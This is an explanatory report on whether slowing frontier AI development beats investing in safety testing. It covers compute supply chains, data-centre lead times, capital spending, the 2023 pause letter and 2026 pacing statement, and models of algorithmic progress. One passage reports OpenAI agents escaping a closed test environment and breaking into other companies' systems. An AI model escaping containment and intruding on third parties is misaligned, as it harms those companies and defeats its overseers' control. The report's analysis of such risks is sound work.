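# Changing the timing of frontier AI development, compared with investing in safety testing

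## What does it mean to change the timing of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the companies that build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which someone has to buy, house, power and choose how to use. Changing the timing of frontier AI usually means speeding up or slowing down its development at any of these steps, which a government, an investor or the company itself can do. Some people think that later would be safer. Others think that the dates will barely move whatever anyone does, and that money and staff would do more good in testing models for dangers and building protections against them. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "delay" can refer to several different events.

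### Compute, training and testing

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Analysts measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. A cluster is a large set of AI chips wired together, usually on one site, so they can work on the same job. The job that matters most to the timing debate is the training run, the process that produces a model. During the run, software goes through many examples and adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model when the model makes mistakes.

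In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from a very large body of text, images and other data. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model further on selected examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning, or RL). They alternate between this and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

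Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as only moderately compute-intensive. They find that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, although larger pretraining runs still help. By August 2026 the RL stage was large enough to be scheduled separately. OpenAI wrote of its "largest planned frontier RL run" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anyone who tracks frontier progress by watching for very large pretraining runs will therefore miss part of it.

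Safety testing, or evaluation, measures what a model can do and what it tends to do, to find dangers before or after release. Safeguards reduce those dangers. They include filters against misuse, monitoring, security, and alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. A test does not change the model, so people have to act on the results, for example by adding a safeguard or holding the model back. Because a bad result can cause a delay, testing and timing are less separate than the debate tends to assume.

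### Four dates

When people speak of the "arrival" of a more powerful AI, they may mean any of four things:

1. A company or its supplier switches on a new cluster.
2. A training run starts, perhaps on that cluster and perhaps on older chips.
3. A model inside the company reaches some capability.
4. The company releases the model to customers or the public.

These events can be months apart, and one can happen without the next. The owner of a new cluster may use it to serve existing customers. A company may also keep a finished model for its own staff. Bengio and colleagues call this internal deployment, and outsiders know especially little about it.

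OpenAI's model Astra shows how far apart the last two can be. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, as it reported the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's risk rules, that level means, roughly, that a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the level and said that it planned to make it available soon. More than three weeks after concluding that Astra might have the capability, OpenAI had still not released it. The capability probably existed before 6 August, because a model can have an ability before anyone runs the test that finds it.

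Some measures move only one of the dates. In the summer of 2026, US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of another model, GPT-5.6, and split it into restricted tiers, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Most customers got the model later, but the capability that worried the officials already existed, and delaying a rollout does nothing directly to clusters or training runs. Unless someone separately forbids it, a company in that position can keep using the model in-house, including for work on the next one. Late releases may have an indirect effect by delaying the revenue that pays for clusters, but that effect is much weaker than that of an order to stop training.

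Delays are also hard to measure. The length of a delay is the gap between the date something happened and the date it would otherwise have happened, which nobody ever observes. When OpenAI held back work on Astra, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) could only report that a release "could be delayed", because the timing had been unclear to begin with. Ordinary slips in a company's schedule are also hard for outsiders to distinguish from the effect of a policy.

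### Tractability

Tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort can be expected to change an outcome. For timing, it is the expected shift in a date divided by the effort put into shifting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign costs $10 million and raises by one percentage point the chance of a rule that would delay large training runs by six months. The expected delay is 1% of six months, which is a little under two days, or between four and five hours per million dollars.

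Is that a lot? Tractability cannot answer this, because it leaves open whether a delay does any good. The value of effort on timing is a product of two factors:

value per unit of effort = (delay per unit of effort) × (good done per unit of delay)

The second factor could be large if safety researchers use the time well, or negative if the delay lets a less careful developer take the lead. If it is negative, high tractability makes matters worse. A person can consistently believe that a year's delay would be enormously valuable but that spending money on it is a waste, or that delay is easy to bring about but a bad idea. Arguments about slowing AI often switch from one factor to the other partway through.

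Tractability concerns extra effort on top of what others already do, so a crowded field can have achieved a great deal and still offer little to the next donor. It also depends on who makes the effort. US officials could hold up the rollout of GPT-5.6, for example, but even a charity with a large budget could not have done so directly. A comparison with safety testing therefore needs to specify whose extra effort is being compared. It also needs a common unit, because comparing hours of delay with dangerous behaviours found in a test requires an estimate of how much each lowers the risk.

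### Pacing, pauses and halts

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without stopping development. One way would be to cap annual growth in the compute used for new models. A pause temporarily stops some or all frontier training, unlike a permanent halt.

Some proposals fall between a pause and a permanent halt. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) page lists a September 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The prohibition would have no set end date and would stay in place until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely.

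Much of the recent interest in pacing comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI models to build better AI models, which then speed up the next round. Part of this is already routine. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Humans still direct the work. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* says the worry is about the next step, when models might improve their successors with minimal human involvement.

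If each generation of AI models speeds up development of the next, a month of delay holds back more progress the later it comes. For example, if the first generation takes 12 months to build and each generation cuts the time for the next by a quarter, the first four take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. That is about 33 months in total, compared with 48 at a constant pace. A one-month delay then holds back a twelfth of a generation at the start and about a fifth of one by the fourth generation. Nobody knows whether the real speed-up will be a quarter or a tenth, or whether chip shortages will cancel most of it.

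### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

The question first reached a wide audience on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signatories called on all AI companies to begin an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

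The signatories wanted companies and independent experts to use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols, strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would meanwhile build up regulators, track large pools of compute, and fund safety research. The signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general.

Of the four dates, the letter sought to delay the start of training runs. It gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", which would have made the pause hard to verify. It also included an early form of the idea of pacing, quoting OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". No frontier company adopted the six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and the total rose only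 to 31,810 over the next three years.

In 2026 the pressure began to come from inside the industry. Axios dates the change to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of speed, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

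One week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,100 signatories that day, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026), and more than 1,200 within a day. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. In a single sentence, the signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say this is needed because competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

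So the signatories asked for the means to slow down, but, as Nolan says explicitly, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Other coverage blurred this distinction. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) told CNN's readers that the employees had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The request also has a different target from the 2023 one. Automated AI development happens inside the companies, so restrictions on release would hardly affect it, and the tools would have to apply to training runs or the internal use of models.

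It is less clear how much the list of names proves. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, reproduces a count from the evening of publication, with 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. These are about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff, based on LinkedIn numbers. Half the names came from Anthropic, though senior people signed at a far higher rate than the average employee. Mowshowitz attributes the breadth of support to the wording, particularly the choice of "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours much stricter limits, calls "pace" a weasel word. He would have preferred the statement to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

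The signatories also disagree among themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that his colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

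## What decides when a very large cluster or training run arrives?

A company can switch on a cluster only when it has all the chips, memory, power, buildings and money it needs. The input that takes longest to secure sets the date, and speeding up the others doesn't change it. The people who can move the date are mostly those who control whichever input is scarcest at the time.

### The clusters of 2026

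In early November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, had led the ranking in September but was now second at about 946 MW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824 MW, slightly more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average.

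Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts therefore also measure capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used older chip. By that measure Colossus 2 was still the largest site in the world, with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but it expects nothing meaningfully bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight should then pass Colossus 2 in October 2027 (2 million H100 equivalents), followed by QTS Cedar Rapids in November (3.5 million) and Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 (3.7 million).

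The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than that, about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate, although data on closed models since early 2025 are thin. Part of the difference comes from longer runs, with training time growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this lengthening to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a company would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

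Companies can also give a training run a larger share of their chips. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final training run takes up only a small part of research spending on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. So a company whose new cluster is late can often postpone some experiments and start the run on the chips it has.

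### From order to delivery

How long a company waits depends on how much it wants. Edelman and Ho put numbers on this in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*:

| One company's investment in compute | What someone has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
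| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design most of the chips that frontier companies use, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins processor and memory on a common base. If TSMC's existing factories cannot meet an order, its next option is to add machines to them. Those machines come largely from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. TSMC then has to install and tune them.

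TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way around the world, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October investor call. It has moved the start of its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027 and announced another factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan for the first half of 2028. If TSMC keeps to that date, the Tainan factory will go from announcement to production in less than two years, compared with the four to five in the table, partly because TSMC was already expanding there.

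TSMC left its 2026 capital budget at $60–64 billion even though it raised its sales forecast (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). That is about a twelfth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that year. If TSMC expands cautiously, companies that need its chips have to wait. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who think TSMC is asserting this bargaining power more and more openly. Musk wants to build his own chip factory, Terafab, but TSMC is already in talks about it and insists on running any factory the two share.

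Memory may be an even tighter limit. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside them, and its main makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. By the end of September 2026, Micron had committed more than 75% of its planned production for fiscal 2027, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* (2026). SK Hynix has sold over half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 in long-term deals, and one of its new factories, a $13 billion plant, will not start up until 2030, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

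Samsung said in July that the memory shortage would probably run through 2028, and SK Hynix now says it will last until 2030 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Both companies gain when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, which is a reason to trust their forecasts less. But customers have also committed money in the expectation of a long shortage, including $32 billion pledged to Micron. More investment will not help quickly, because advanced memory keeps getting harder to make (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Memory makers also have a reason to limit their investment. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of overcapacity later on, and the return on a factory that opens in 2030 depends on demand at that time.

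In the short run, memory makers can supply AI customers faster by diverting capacity from other products. They have already switched production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, which has left less for servers, PCs and phones. AI buyers who pay enough can therefore get their clusters a little sooner.

No single firm supplies electric power to the whole industry. Each site depends on its local utility and on whoever grants the permits, and a site with no spare grid capacity nearby needs new generation. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Edelman and Ho assume two to three years because they expect AI companies to pay to remove some of the obstacles. Many companies do not want to wait for the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW publicly announced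 since early 2021, and the developers of the largest intend to build and run their own off-grid supply.

The buildings usually take one to two years to construct, and the largest take somewhat longer. Musk's companies built the first Colossus, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, so a determined owner can cut the usual time by far more than half. Developers also open big sites one building at a time, so the first chips can start running while the rest of the site is still under construction.

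### Capital

In January 2026 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend at least $640 billion on capital projects during the year. By October, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put the figure at $720–740 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks that a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely, and Bank of America estimates as much as $1.16 trillion, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian outlet LaC News24. A handful of boards could slow the whole build-out, because these four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

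Investors might be able to influence the four companies, whose spending has used up most of their spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies have turned to borrowing, and together with Oracle they issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of the year. When the companies reported their results in late October, big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Google's parent, Alphabet, lost 13% of its value.

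None of this has visibly changed the plans. Google still expects its spending to rise significantly in 2027, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." But the companies' share prices fell after they spoke, and if a board becomes worried in November, the next round of guidance will reflect it.

The money ultimately has to come from people who pay for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their revenue supports the cloud companies' orders. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% during the year to May. Anthropic then spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI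 scaling*. Other AI products do not yet cover their costs. Meta describes its Muse model as very compute-intensive to run and expects it to become profitable only after large efficiency gains.

A fall in AI revenue would affect the earlier steps in this chain slowly. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Most chips and buildings under contract will arrive even if demand is lower than expected, so a market crash in 2027 would probably affect the clusters of 2029 more than those of 2027.

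### Late sites and early ones

In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion and blamed delayed "third party capacity deliveries", meaning capacity it had ordered from other companies. This is a clear case of physical delays affecting one of the biggest buyers, though Fitzgerald doesn't report which sites were delayed or for how long. At its third-quarter rate, Microsoft spends $5 billion in about ten days, but the delay at any one building could be much longer.

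Colossus 2 is behind at least one outside forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that the site would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026. In November it had about 1.1 million, a fifth less. Epoch AI (2026) now expects it to have 1.8 million when it is completed in 2027, at a cost of $58 billion. The site seems to be only months behind the forecast, and part of that gap may be forecasting error.

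Other sites are on or ahead of their expected dates. The developer Crusoe aimed to have 1.2 gigawatts running at Abilene in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 824 MW covers only the computers, and adding its usual 40% for cooling and other overheads brings the total to about 1.15 gigawatts. Edelman and Ho expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking puts its completion in 2028. That may be optimistic, since Meta won't start paying rent on its Louisiana project, which includes Hyperion, until 2029.

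These cases do not give an average delay, and the published data make one hard to calculate. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so its list leaves out projects cancelled before construction. It estimates that 80% of its opening dates for sites near the record are right to within three months, so a six-week delay would fall within the margin of error. It also thinks delays are more likely than early openings.

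### Will longer lead times slow the build-out?

Edelman and Ho argue that the build-out will slow even if nobody tries to slow it. Investors are unsure whether a cluster a thousand times larger would be profitable, so they will buy perhaps ten times more compute and wait to see the returns from a product based on it before deciding on the next step. Each tenfold step also takes about a year longer to deliver than the one before. In mid-2025 OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho estimate that lengthening lead times would delay this to about 2035.

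But spending rose in 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the big cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release and was still in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

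The assumption that investors wait seems to be the weak point. They could learn whether AI would sell before the next cluster arrived, because Anthropic more than tripled its revenue in a quarter with the chips it could already get. Buyers also reserved memory and factory capacity years ahead, before they knew what the last round would earn.

The physical half of the argument has held up better. A memory factory that opens in 2030 is the kind of delay Edelman and Ho had in mind, and the record for the largest site will barely grow for about 15 months, after doubling every seven months. But Epoch AI expects the record to be back on trend by early 2028. If so, the gap will look more like large sites arriving in bunches than a lasting slowdown.

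One year cannot settle a forecast about 2035. The longest lead times in the table apply to a company with $300 billion of compute, which OpenAI does not yet have. Edelman and Ho are also unsure how large the effect is. Their best guess is a year per tenfold step, but elsewhere in the same article they treat eight months as the central figure and four as plausible. Money may become the tighter limit before lead times do. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's spare compute, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling capital spending every year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

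### One late site or a late industry

Suppose QTS Cedar Rapids opens a year late, in November 2028, and everything else arrives on Epoch AI's dates. The record for a single site would then reach 3.5 million H100 equivalents on 1 January 2028, when Hyperion passes that level, instead of on 15 November 2027, a delay of 47 days.

The effect on the world's total compute is smaller still. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.5 times a year, it reaches 125 million by the end of 2027. The missing 3.5 million is less than 3% of that, or about eleven days of growth. The loss would be even smaller if the owner found power for the chips somewhere else.

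A delay is a bigger problem for the company that was counting on the site. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle held about 500,000 H100 equivalents, perhaps half of the compute Anthropic used, so a year's delay there would have hurt. But a company can rent compute elsewhere. The five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's supply at the time, and in 2026 Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1 from xAI, a direct competitor. If the late company still falls behind, its rivals carry on, and whichever developer leads sets the frontier.

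If every site and every chip delivery from the end of 2026 onwards slipped by a year, the record cluster size would reach 3.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2028, a year late. The world would end 2027 with 50 million H100 equivalents instead of 125 million, and nobody would have a spare cluster larger than the delayed one to rent out.

The leaders could still reduce the delay by outbidding everyone else. If OpenAI and Anthropic had expected a fifth of the 125 million, they would need half of the 50 million to stay on schedule. The difference would have to come from advertising systems, cloud customers and smaller AI companies, and the price of outbidding them would probably keep the two companies well short of half. Frontier compute would therefore slip by somewhat less than a year, and the delay in capabilities would depend on how closely they follow compute. In the simple model in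 *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks models can complete.

Very few things can delay the whole industry at once. A long stoppage at TSMC, a worse memory shortage, or bond investors refusing to lend to the big cloud companies would do it, but a dispute over one data-centre campus would not. Similarly, export controls and data-centre restrictions can change the timing of frontier development only if they affect an input that all the leading companies share or delay many sites at once.

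## How much later would capabilities arrive if compute grew more slowly?

A developer can make a model more capable by training it with more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Researchers multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods and call the result effective compute. A company with three times the chips and a method twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. A limit on chips directly slows only the growth in compute. How long it delays new capabilities depends on whether the search for better methods also needs more and more chips, and on how much of that search AI models can take over.

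### From chips to task length

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker published the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* in November 2025. They measure an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) developed this measure and found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

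In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second equation is a standard one from the economics of research, and it gives the speed at which methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how much harder new ideas are to find as methods get better. Because ideas get harder to find, a constant E produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. Methods can keep improving at a steady rate only if E keeps growing, and their growth rate then settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so methods improve almost as fast as E grows.

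If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes between four and five times as much effective compute. Because γ and λ/β are both constants in the model, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. With human researchers as a second input to the search for methods, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

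To check the first equation, they compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same methods and differ mainly in training compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after they corrected for the fact that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data.

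Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the line flattened a little at the top. The check also covers only half of the model, because nobody can tell from families that hold methods constant whether finding better methods takes more compute.

The illustrative forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. On this path, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. A model that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and a model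 that completes one-week tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI's later spending does not contradict these projections. The company planned a threefold rise for 2026, well before the projected slowdown, and the total may include compute for serving customers, which the model leaves out.

The assumed seven-month doubling time is a bigger problem. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated data, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, but warns that the change could be an artefact. If that pace continued from late 2025, OpenAI's models would reach one-month tasks in about 2027, before the company's projected slowdown began, so the four-year delay would disappear.

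Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds faster progress on three of four measures. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs does not seem to have sped up to match. If it did not, the faster progress came largely from a new method, and capability growth is less strictly proportional to compute growth than the model implies.

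Whitfill and colleagues openly state their main assumption, that compute limits the search for better methods and research labour, human or AI, does not. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI models improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If that process began, their forecast would no longer hold.

### Do better methods need more compute?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined how much compute past improvements had taken. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models these build on. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted how fast the hardware was.

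Many of the improvements took little compute to develop. The researchers who invented the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the improvements took hardly any operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips at once. The inventors of ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

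Barnett then counted how many of the improvements researchers could still have found under a compute cap. About half needed no more than eight H100s, or no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

If all 36 improvements were equally valuable and their gains multiplied, losing half of them would mean that methods that had been getting three times more efficient each year would get only about 1.7 times more efficient. But eight chips is an extremely strict limit. Slower growth at a company that already has hundreds of thousands of chips would have prevented few of the 36, if any.

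Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, most later testing at larger scale, post-training work, and anything closed companies keep secret, so the real requirements could be much higher. But researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

In both papers, researchers use more compute per improvement every year. Barnett finds that the number of operations per improvement grows about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware 2.1-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute per improvement rises because ideas get harder to find, so slower growth in compute slows the search almost in proportion. But researchers who get more chips each year may use them whether they need them or not. If so, they could use less compute per improvement for some time and find new methods nearly as fast as before.

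The papers disagree most about a moderate slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues would expect it to hold back algorithmic progress within months, while Barnett's data suggest that frontier companies have far more chips than most experiments require. The gap may narrow, because if Barnett's trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at that level might slow progress, but 1,000 H100s is still a small fraction of what a frontier company owns.

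Compute could also matter without affecting the discovery of new algorithms, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retested earlier improvements on small language models. Most gave modest benefits that did not depend on scale and totaled less than tenfold, whereas earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance.

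If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the apparently steady discovery comes from bigger training runs making better use of old ideas. Slower compute growth would reduce that part straight away, even if researchers had as many new ideas as before. However, the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable connections), so the conclusions about the frontier depend on a very long extrapolation.

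### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6, and Barnett uses 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several similar figures, including Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 in 2025. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 from time horizons, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

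Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, and its estimates are above the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training. That range is for catching up with a capability that some developer has already reached. Progress at the frontier may be slower, because followers can learn from the leader's published work and its models' outputs.

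According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data. If so, counting inventions such as the transformer misses much of the progress, and experiments with new designs may matter less than they seem to.

To illustrate how much depends on these numbers, suppose a capability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and reaches the target in about 2.6 years. If training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve at the same rate, reaching the target takes about 3.4 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress.

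| Methods improve each year by a factor of | Years to target, compute grows 5x a year | Years to target, compute grows 2.5x a year | Years to target, compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

If methods improve threefold a year, freezing compute delays the capability by almost four years. If they improve sixtyfold a year, the delay is about six months. A fixed cap on compute also restricts less over time. A capability that needs ten times the compute the cap allows becomes possible under the cap after about two years if methods improve threefold a year, and after ten months if they improve sixteenfold.

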